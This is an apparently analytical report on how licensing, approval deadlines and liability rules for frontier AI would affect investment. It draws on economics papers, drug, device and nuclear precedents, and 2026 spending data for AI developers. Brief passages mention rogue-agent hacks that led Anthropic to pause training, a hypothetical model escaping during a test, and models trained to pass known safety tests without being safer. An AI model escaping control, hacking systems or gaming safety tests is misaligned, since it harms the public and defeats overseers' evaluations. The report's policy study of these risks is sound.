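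The weakness of a licence to train is that the regulator must decide before anyone can test the model. Belfield accepts that people often discover what a system can do only after training, or even after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some abilities may not be determined until training is complete. A regulator working from forecasts would refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones.

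Approval in stages would reduce this problem. Suppose the chance of refusal is 60%. If the refusal comes at release, the developer can expect to lose $840 million, so it doesn't start. If it comes after the first $1 billion of training, the developer can expect to make $1.56 billion, because it avoids spending the other $4 billion if the regulator refuses. But the test has to work on a partly trained model, and some dangerous abilities may appear only later in training.

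### Regulating the company

A company licence could use the trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, which is spending $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They don't endorse a licence, but they describe a range of possible duties for companies that meet the trigger, from disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspection required of nuclear power plants.

They prefer to regulate companies partly because the danger can change without a new model. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank can suddenly become unsafe if its procedures fail, and they think AI developers are more like banks. A developer can make an existing model more dangerous by connecting it to other systems. It can also let a spy steal a research secret that no model licence would cover.

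Licensing individual models would also require regulators to decide how much retraining turns an old model into a new one, and whether computing used for failed runs or for generating training data counts towards a threshold. They could avoid these questions by applying regulation only once a dangerous ability is discovered, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for one.

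A company licence also gives an established developer something valuable to lose. Suppose its licence is worth $20 billion in future profits, and a risky model would add $1 billion but carry a 10% chance that the regulator withdraws the licence. The expected loss of $2 billion is larger than the gain, so the developer should drop the model or make it safer. A start-up with no other products would have much less to lose and might take the risk.

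A regulator would hesitate to withdraw a company's licence if that would cut off thousands of customers who depend on its older models, so the threat of withdrawal is weaker in that case. A threat to suspend the licence only for new models would be more credible.

### Amodei's power to block

The power to block model releases, which Amodei proposed in June 2026, would work much like a licence requirement. Outside evaluators would have to test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

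Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law that would cover only developers that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Starting within six months of the law's passage, each of these developers would have to regularly hire an independent evaluator to examine its models and safeguards and publish a review of its risk report.

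A government agency could then act in four situations:

- the developer has not published the required reports or completed the evaluation
- the evaluator is not qualified or not independent
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place

The developer may release a model unless the agency objects, so this is not strictly a licence. The developer also has a good deal of control over how likely a block is, because it can publish its reports on time, choose a qualified evaluator and give that evaluator proper access. Only the last situation depends on how dangerous the model is, and better safeguards can reduce that risk too.

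One possible penalty is a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, which would work like suspending a company licence. A developer that rushed the evaluation of one model would risk losing revenue from the next, and that loss may be far larger than a fine.

In November Amodei extended the proposed power to training and internal use. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes another principle, that models would have to meet safety and security standards matched to their level of capability. If a developer's security fell short, officials could stop the training run.

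Developers may not face a licence requirement soon. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that follow industry practice had passed.

### How fast should a risky technology spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how a regulator should act while people are still learning how harmful a technology is. In their model, many sectors can adopt a productive but possibly harmful technology, and adoption can be hard to reverse. It is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. Businesses left alone adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the harm.

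If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing $10 billion of benefits this year, and a 20% chance of doing $15 billion of damage instead. Adoption is irreversible, but waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is safe. If next year's figures are the same, adopting now is worth $10 billion on average over the two years, and waiting is worth $8 billion. If the benefits and the damage both triple next year, adopting now is worth $20 billion and waiting is worth $24 billion. Waiting gives up only this year's benefit in both cases, but in the second it could avoid three times as much damage next year.

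This reasoning holds only if people can learn about a technology's harms by waiting. Gans (2024) studies the case in which they learn only by using the technology. They then learn nothing under a complete ban, so a limited release is more useful.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they favour a tax on machine learning combined with limits for particular sectors. A developer could then, for example, sell to software companies before it was allowed to sell to hospitals. This should deter developers less than a complete ban on release, especially if most of their customers are in the sectors where sales are allowed first.

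The incentive depends largely on whether each new model's revenue has to start from zero. If the hypothetical model's revenue rose steadily from zero to $400 million a week over its 26-week life, it would earn $5.2 billion and barely cover its training cost. If revenue grew more slowly at first, rising with the square of time to the same peak, the model would earn only about $3.5 billion, and the developer would not train it. But if a sector stayed open once regulators had opened it, later models could earn their full revenue there from the first day.

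### A fixed charge and a hard limit

Developers usually learn about a technology's dangers before regulators do, and may not disclose them. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives the best worst-case outcome across everything the developer might learn. The rule they arrive at has a fixed charge for starting development, no charge for continuing, and a hard quota on how far development may go.

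The following example uses invented figures, in billions of dollars. The regulator's valuation covers the effect on the public before any charge.

| Level of development | Developer's expected gain | Regulator's valuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | −4 | 2 |

The regulator sets the quota at level 2, where the total is highest, and charges $5 billion, which is the developer's entire expected gain at that level. A developer that expects to learn nothing along the way is then only just willing to start. The chance to learn more can only make starting more attractive, because the developer can stop early if the news is bad.

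Once the developer has paid, the charge no longer affects its decisions. In the model, the developer always wants at least as much development as the regulator does, so if the developer becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The quota is for the opposite case, in which each month without a disaster may make the developer slightly more confident, so it continues even though the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit the result for the public can be arbitrarily bad.

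A large charge can prevent good projects. If the regulator overestimated the developer's gain and charged $6 billion, the developer would not start. In a version where the regulator is unsure of the gain, it bases the charge on the least profitable case it considers plausible, so a more profitable developer keeps the extra gain.

### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting delays the benefits. The paper recommends a cap that the regulator can raise as information arrives, with no charge below it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale where it would stop if it controlled development itself.

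This regulator gives no weight to money raised from charges. Given the figures in the table and no new information, it would set the cap at level 1. The developer would keep its $2 billion gain and have a stronger incentive to start than under the $5 billion charge, but it could not go as far. A cautious developer might stay below the cap for a while so that it could still hold back if it received bad news.

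The speed limit is the only rule that guarantees the best worst-case result for any developer the model allows and that the regulator would have no reason to replace later. This matters because developers can ignore a threat they expect officials to abandon. The finding assumes that the regulator wants only what is best for the public, but real regulators also face lobbying.

A developer facing such a cap would have reason to keep ordering computing capacity if it expected the cap to rise soon. It would order less if it thought the cap would stay fixed for years, even if its current project were legal. Amodei's waiting period for AI research would limit speed in a similar way, though its length would depend less directly on what people had learned.

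Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's models have only one developer, so nobody else can build the technology while that developer waits. The models show how to control a developer that knows more than its regulator, but they don't determine how tight a cap should be when a foreign rival is four to eight months behind.

### Rules or discretion?

Two licensing systems that refuse the same models can affect investment differently if one makes its refusals easier to predict. Suppose developers are considering ten models, each of which would cost $5 billion and earn $10.4 billion, and a regulator would refuse two of them as too dangerous. If nobody can predict which two, each developer sees a 20% chance of refusal and an expected profit of $3.32 billion. All ten go ahead, and the developers waste $10 billion on models they can't sell. If published criteria let developers identify the two in advance, they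 drop those and train the other eight, which are now more attractive investments because they no longer carry a risk of refusal.

Developers can plan more easily for criteria about security, testing and safeguards than for criteria about capability, because a model's abilities are hard to predict. But published criteria also let a developer train a model to pass a known test without making it safer.

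Deadlines limit how long a developer must wait. In the invented example, each week of restriction costs the developer $360 million, after counting the tenth of normal revenue that approved customers still bring in. If a review takes four weeks in 80% of cases but lasts the model's whole useful life in the others, the average is 8.4 weeks and the expected loss is about $3 billion. A firm four-week limit would reduce that to at most $1.44 billion.

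The law must also settle what happens when the deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires a federal evaluation before release but doesn't let the evaluators block a model, and lets developers go ahead if the evaluation isn't finished in time. Such a rule works only if the agency has the capacity to finish its reviews on time. If five developers each submitted four new models a year, the agency would have 20 to review. If each review occupied one team for a month, two teams could just handle them if they arrived at an even rate, but releases often come close together, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did in November. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, developers could be refused because the agency didn't have enough staff.

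An appeal reduces the developer's loss on a refused model only if the court rules before the restriction would have ended anyway. Suppose a developer faces a refusal for the whole 26 weeks and has a 50% chance of overturning it. A ruling after six weeks reduces the average restriction to 16 weeks and the expected loss from $9.36 billion to $5.76 billion. A ruling after six months saves the developer nothing on that model, though it may help with later ones.

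Anthropic's framework lists several such protections for legislators to choose from. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty, and emergency measures could expire after a set period unless the court upheld them. The agency might also have to treat equally capable models alike, and could be barred from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls for a clear procedure for blocking models, but says the government must be able to act when private evaluators fail. That is a good objection to the last of Anthropic's options. If intelligence officials discovered a danger that the evaluator had missed, an agency that could act only on the listed violations might have to let the release go ahead. Some discretion is probably worth its cost to investors, particularly if it covers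 only emergencies and expires quickly.

States may also set their own rules. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If four authorities each had an independent 10% chance of blocking a model, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would block it. The real chance would probably be lower, because the authorities would rely on similar evidence, and a developer refused by one state might lose only its customers there. Even so, a predictable federal process helps a developer less if the developer must also satisfy several other regulators.

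### Do licences protect established developers?

Anthropic's critics suspect its motives. Axios predicted in June that some would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was already winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

A licence can protect large companies because much of its cost is the same for every developer. If qualifying costs $50 million, that adds 1% to the cost of a $5 billion model but 50% to the cost of a $100 million one. Qualifying may also take months and require specialists a start-up doesn't have.

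A licence requirement can increase what licensed developers earn by keeping competitors out. In the earlier example of two developers, A and B, each makes $2 billion when both train a new model. If the requirement keeps B out, A makes $5.4 billion by training. So A would be better off than in open competition as long as the licence cost it less than $3.4 billion.

When B is training a model, A gains $2 billion by training one too, because it would otherwise make nothing. If the licence requirement excludes B, A gains $2.4 billion, because it would make $5.4 billion from the new model instead of $3 billion from its older ones. A licence meant to restrain frontier development could therefore give the leading developer more reason to build, as long as the licence cost A less than $400 million. But A would be under less pressure to hurry, since B could no longer take its customers while A waited.

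Whether this happens depends on whom the rule excludes. Anthropic's current rivals, such as Google and OpenAI, could easily afford a licence. Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what developers spend on a frontier model. The rule is most likely to exclude companies that might have become rivals later.

Supporters reply that a high threshold would exempt most of them. A start-up spending $100 million a year would need no licence under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, or under Anthropic's if its AI revenue was also below $500 million. Some companies might stay just below the threshold, or split their research among subsidiaries to avoid it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that courts could deal with subsidiaries, as they already do in banking and employment law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

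The threshold becomes harder to defend as dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop. A small company might eventually be able to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Regulators would have to leave such companies alone or lower the threshold and bring back the barrier to entry.

Belfield's method of enforcement could create a higher barrier to new companies than any fee. Governments would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submitted to oversight. That would make secret training runs much harder, but a new company couldn't begin without official approval, so a slow or biased regulator could protect established developers for years.

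Sharing the cost of tests would help companies that are above the threshold but much smaller than the leaders. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund as one way to keep evaluators independent of the developers they examine. If six developers each needed a $20 million evaluation and paid into the fund in proportion to revenue, one with 1% of their combined revenue would pay $1.2 million.

Competing private evaluators could also keep prices down and prevent one slow office from delaying every newcomer. But developers might choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic therefore suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing an evaluator for its leniency, but it would also weaken competition on price and speed, because developers couldn't choose on those grounds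 either.

That competition does not exist yet. ARI wants the government to provide the evaluations first and hand some of the work to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. In the first years, a new developer's chances would therefore depend less on competition between evaluators than on whether a single agency had enough staff and treated the developer the same way it treated Google.

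## Did permission and liability rules deter investment in other industries?

Other industries have had licensing and liability rules for decades, and these rules have often reduced the number of new products. They did the most harm when a rule used up much of the time in which a product could earn money, when firms could not tell what officials would want, or when a supplier's possible liability far exceeded its profit. They had less effect when a government wanted the technology enough to pay for it or take over its risks. Most of the studies count products, patents or trials, so they are weaker evidence about investment.

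### New drugs after 1962

From 1938, a US company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked. It gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the deadline by which the agency had to object to a drug.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs Americans would have had without the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. In this equation, companies want more drugs on sale as the market grows, and each year they close about two thirds of the gap between the number they want and the number they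 have. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire fall to the law. He estimated that the law did patients as much net harm as a 5% to 10% tax on drugs.

The equation uses only 15 years of data, and it attributes the effects of anything else that changed around 1962 to the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists several other possible causes. Scientists might have already made the easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and safety tests were becoming more sophisticated and expensive.

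All of these would have affected the United Kingdom too, but until 1971 it did not require formal proof that a drug worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in the United Kingdom. From a fuller statistical comparison, Grabowski and colleagues concluded that regulation had made each new American drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop, which was more than a third of the total rise in cost. The true effect may be larger, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market. But the comparison includes only two years of British data from before the law.

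Neither study shows that companies cut their research budgets. The industry's research spending rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell, although spending might have risen faster without the law. Companies also sold a growing share of drugs discovered in the United States to British patients before American ones.

A similar rise in costs would hurt an AI developer badly. If a rule doubled the cost of the hypothetical $5 billion model, its profit would fall from $5.4 billion to $400 million. Delay would hurt even more. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. The extra 20 months were about a tenth of a drug's then-standard 17-year patent. But if each AI model earned well for only 26 weeks, a 20-month delay would outlast three generations of models. A developer could still use an unapproved model internally, though, whereas a drug company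 can do little with an unapproved drug except test it.

Approval rules can also protect innovators from imitators. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* examines the 2017 easing of rules for generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing drugs. More companies entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan calculates that making it easier to sell copies discourages the development of new drugs, but that consumers gain more from competition than they lose. A leading AI developer might benefit from a licence rule that delayed cheap models distilled from its own.

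### Long trials and shorter protection

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied the delay caused by clinical trials, which varies between cancers. A company must usually show that its drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time if they already live for many years. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while one for early-stage prostate cancer took 18. If a company filed a 20-year patent at the start of each trial, the first drug would have 17 years of protection left when its trial ended, and the second would have two.

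Budish and colleagues matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of 201 groups of patients, defined by type and stage of cancer. When a group's five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, it had 8.7% fewer trials. Budish and colleagues also looked at blood cancers, because scientists might have had fewer good ideas for treating early cancers. Regulators accept blood-cell counts and similar measures as early evidence that a blood cancer drug works, so a trial need not take longer when patients live longer. Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Long trials also seemed to discourage private companies more than public funders, who have less need of a patent.

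Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The estimate uses blood cancers as a guide to what would happen with other cancers if trials were shorter. The study also measures research by the number of trials instead of the money spent, and the sponsor is unknown for about half of the trials. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* objects that the trial registry is not a random sample. It is also unclear whether companies avoided long trials because of patents or because their managers were impatient.

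A 13-week review would similarly use up half of an AI model's 26-week useful life. But if the review also delayed competitors' models, that useful life would be longer, unlike a patent's term, which runs regardless of what competitors do.

The blood-cancer result also suggests that regulators could protect investment by finding faster tests, provided the tests predict the outcomes that matter. In prostate cancer, levels of a protein called PSA tend to rise with the disease, but a drug that lowers them may not help patients live longer. An AI model could likewise pass a quick safety test and still behave dangerously in real use.

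### Medical devices under lighter rules

The United States puts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, the least risky, generally need only register their factories. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device resembles one already on sale, which costs about $24 million on average and delays a product by ten months. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. These figures come from a survey of mostly young companies, which may have found the process harder than experienced companies would.

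*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not moved, including some that it moved later. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new device submissions rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the measure and the comparison group. Submissions rose immediately, probably because companies had products waiting, while patents rose gradually as new research produced results.

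Small and inexperienced firms responded most. The number of companies making their first FDA submission rose by 600%, but from a low base. The rate went from one every ten years for each type of device to about one every 17 months.

The Class III result is based on only 12 device types. Commenting on an earlier draft, Fiedler warned in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that devices chosen for lighter rules differ greatly from others in Class III, so the same change might not help the rest. Rogers found a 62% rise in patents when devices moved from Class II to Class I, but the rise was not statistically significant in his preferred comparison.

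The safety results are less certain. Serious incidents did not rise significantly after moves from Class III to Class II, and they fell after moves to Class I. Rogers thinks liability explains part of the fall, because a company in Class I can no longer defend itself in court by saying the FDA cleared its device. The improvement was greatest at large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit. However, Fiedler pointed out that the incident database began to include reports from hospitals, distributors and manufacturers at different times in the 1990s. Many moves to Class I happened then, so changes in reporting could distort the comparison.

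These devices were already established, and officials had evidence of their risks. Rogers's results therefore support easing rules for AI capabilities that people have used safely for some time, but they are weak evidence about the strongest new models. The gains for small firms also don't reliably predict what would happen at five or six large AI developers.

New kinds of medical device are a closer comparison to the most capable AI models. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk device of its kind took 34% longer to approve than those that followed, a difference of about 7.2 months. The extra wait added at least 7% to the cost of reaching the market. Approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, which suggests that much of the delay came from officials and companies working out what evidence to require. Small companies were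 less likely to go first, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern thinks that timely published guidance would remove some of the uncertainty.

A seven-month delay is a minor problem for a device that sells for many years, but it could use up a frontier model's whole useful life. A rival that started seven months later might also reach customers on the same day. An AI regulator that had to invent tests whenever a new danger appeared could therefore put the developer that went first at a disadvantage, even if it eventually approved every model.

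### Data protection and small digital firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows that a rule can affect investment without requiring prior approval. It took effect in May 2018 and limits how companies may collect and use personal data. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the American companies, European ones had 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. But the study covered only the first months, when investors might have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. A boom in American investment could also make Europe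 look worse, even if European investors had changed nothing.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied products instead of money in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, they found that the law led about a third of apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The missing apps probably include some that would have succeeded, even if many might have had few users, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will become popular. The study's main weakness is that it has no clearly unaffected group for comparison, since almost any app in the store could reach European users.

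These findings are evidence against Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets, at least in the short run. They do not show whether the GDPR discouraged investment permanently, or whether better privacy was worth the cost.

The comparison with frontier AI is weakest on company size. A legal bill that ends a two-person app project would hardly affect a company spending billions of dollars on a model. A large developer could also withhold a model from Europe and recover its training cost elsewhere. But the GDPR is a better guide than drug or device approval in one respect. It also covers data that a company uses only internally, so a developer can't avoid it simply by keeping a product off the market.

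### Lawsuits and the companies they reach

Evidence from large American manufacturers suggests that liability does not always discourage research. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared these companies in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). Up to a moderate level, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research, probably because safer designs could reduce those costs. At very high levels, companies with higher liability costs spent less on research. The study used data from the 1980s and compared different companies, so some of the link could run the other way, since a company that launches many new products may face more lawsuits because of them.

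Implants are a clearer case of deterrence. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had far more money. At about the same time, silicone suppliers faced many lawsuits over breast implants. Some large suppliers then stopped selling materials to any implant maker because they earned little from implants and feared large claims.

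Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with other medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers. Patients' fear of implants in general would not easily explain that difference, because it should have hurt foreign implant makers as well.

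DuPont's own research on such materials did not noticeably decline, because the company had many other customers. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. The timing fits the explanation, but Galasso and Luo present the recovery only as an illustration and do not precisely estimate the law's effect.

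An AI developer resembles DuPont when it sells a general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and software firms. If hospitals bring in 2% of its revenue but most of its expected lawsuits, it may stop serving them and continue training models. Liability would then restrict access and discourage medical start-ups without much slowing the development of the most capable models. The comparison does not hold if a model causes harm regardless of who its customers are, for example by escaping during a test, because the developer could not avoid that liability by dropping a small market.

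Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against the makers of faulty devices themselves, using data on 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major sets of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the affected category. Other firms in that category also submitted fewer devices, but the decline did not spread to other categories, and submissions recovered soon after the cases ended. The companies did not file fewer patents, and the devices they introduced during and after the litigation appeared to be safer.

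A weak product could cause both the lawsuits and the fall in submissions, so Galasso and Luo also used two changes that made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to product quality. One was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded devices approved under the strictest FDA process from many claims, and the other was a change in how much the public could learn about incidents. Both supported the main result. But the study sampled leading companies, so it can't show how many small ones a seven-year case would have ruined.

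An AI developer could find it harder than a device maker to limit a lawsuit's effects to one product. A device maker sued over hip implants can still launch a heart valve, while a frontier developer may sell one underlying model for every purpose. Seven years is also about 14 times a model's 26-week lifetime. A developer that postponed releases for that long because of a lawsuit would fall too far behind to catch up, so it would more likely settle or keep releasing models while it fought the case.

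### When a government wants the technology

American vaccine makers faced many lawsuits in the early 1980s, mostly over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Several manufacturers left the market, and officials feared shortages. In 1986 Lederle, one of the remaining makers, raised its price to $11.40 a dose, including about $8 for liability. Congress responded that year with a law that compensates injured children from a fund without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer.

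Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) studied this law together with two policies that increased demand for other vaccines. According to Galasso and Luo's review of earlier research, the three policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. This supports the view that expected profits affect vaccine research, but it is weak evidence about liability alone, because only the 1986 law involved liability and a guaranteed market encourages investment in a similar way to protection from lawsuits.

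The government stepped in because it wanted children to have the vaccines, and it could estimate the cost from long experience with their side effects. A fund for AI accidents would have no such record. A small tax on each user might pay for ordinary break-ins, but not for a disaster costing trillions of dollars. Vaccines also stay in use for decades, much longer than a frontier model remains worth selling, so their makers can wait years for a new compensation scheme.

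Nuclear power had government protection against liability almost from the start. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American reactor owner had to buy the private insurance then available, which covered $60 million. The government promised another $500 million, and nobody had to pay damages beyond that combined $560 million. Reactor makers had told Congress that they would not go ahead without such a limit. Utilities ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, but later cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973.

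Limited liability was not enough to keep the nuclear power industry growing, partly because of licensing. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it, and regulators decided on the second after the utility had spent most of the money. The Shoreham plant in New York cost about $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially, because state and local officials would not take part in evacuation plans. Safety rules also changed during construction, particularly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so utilities had to redo work while paying interest on their loans.

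But the orders had stopped before that accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made any long project more expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied five decades of American construction costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). They found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Such calculations can't fully separate soft costs from the effects of safety rules, because a rule that changes a design halfway through construction also creates more work for supervisors.

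The United States later introduced a single licence to build and operate a reactor, which removed one risk for developers by granting permission to operate before construction. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received theirs in 2012, but they started commercial operation only in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than twice the original estimate.

While American utilities were cancelling reactor orders, the US Navy kept buying nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy didn't need a licence from the civilian regulator for its reactors, and it didn't have to sell electricity at a competitive price. A determined government can support civilian construction too. France also licensed reactors, but after its government chose nuclear power in 1974, the state-owned electricity company connected more than 50 to the grid in less than 20 years.

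Like Shoreham's owner, an AI developer might finish an expensive model and then fail to get permission to sell it. But the developer could still use the unreleased model for research, whereas an idle reactor has no other use. The effect of a delay also differs. Because a reactor can run for 40 years or more, a two-year delay hurts its owner mainly through interest and other costs, but a frontier model would be obsolete before the delay ended.

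The naval programme is the better comparison if a government restricts public access to AI but wants the strongest models for defence. Public money could then keep frontier training going after the commercial market had closed, but it would have to replace the lost revenue. In the invented example, a restriction lasting the model's whole useful life costs the developer $9.36 billion. A government that wanted a new model every 26 weeks would have to pay that one company nearly $19 billion a year to cover its losses.

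## Has the prospect of restriction reduced investment in frontier AI?

The prospect of restriction has probably not reduced investment in frontier AI by much so far. Anthropic, the developer that the US government restricted most severely, kept buying computing capacity after June 2026, and in November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. Rising investment doesn't rule out some deterrence, though, because developers might have spent even more if they had expected no restrictions.

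### Spending and training plans after June

Anthropic spent 283% more on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Soha. It then bought $5 billion of extra short-term capacity in the third quarter. This helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which cites the company's amended filing. The spending suggests that Anthropic had not become nervous about investing, though some of the capacity was used to serve customers rather than for training.

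Anthropic also kept signing long contracts. It agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, and it made or amended several agreements with SpaceX's AI business between May and October, as Hindustan Times reports. The SpaceX agreements have a short notice period, which a company worried about restrictions might want, but SpaceX may have offered it for its own reasons.

The total of these commitments before June is unclear. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found that the prospectus's table of contractual obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, five later drafts and the public filing of 26 October. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November with a total of $895.4 billion, so there is no earlier total on the same basis for comparison.

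Google and Meta had planned large increases in investment before the June directive. In February, Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors that it would make $175 billion to $185 billion of capital investments in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion, up from about $72 billion in 2025. By the autumn both were seeking new capital while spending heavily on data centres, according to El Comercio, so they do not seem to have cut back. But these data centres also run search, advertising and cloud services, and either company could cancel a frontier model without building fewer of them.

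OpenAI did postpone selling shares to the public. The day before the directive arrived, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had confidentially filed to do so. OpenAI later decided to wait until 2027. El Comercio's explanation is that OpenAI wanted to see how investors treated Anthropic first, and that Altman had called a listing this year inadvisable.

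OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training for a while. In August, OpenAI paused some work on models after finding that Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. It then disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Fear of the government may have contributed to these pauses, but both companies gave safety reasons and later resumed.

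In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei estimated that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company kept training anyway, as one would expect if a model is still worth building after a delay of a few months.

### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly in the quarter after the directive, and this is the evidence most easily read as a sign of harm. The first-quarter figure below comes from Reuters, as cited in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), and the others come from the company's filing.

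| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.9 billion | About 145% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Early reports put third-quarter growth at 45%, based on a slightly lower revenue figure. With either figure, the percentage exaggerates the slowdown, because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of revenue as revenue grows. In dollars, the quarterly increase fell by about a fifth.

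The timing also makes the directive less likely to be the main cause. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported Fable 5's return around 1 July, so nearly all of the lost sales fell in the second quarter, when growth was fastest. The model's return should have helped growth in the third quarter.

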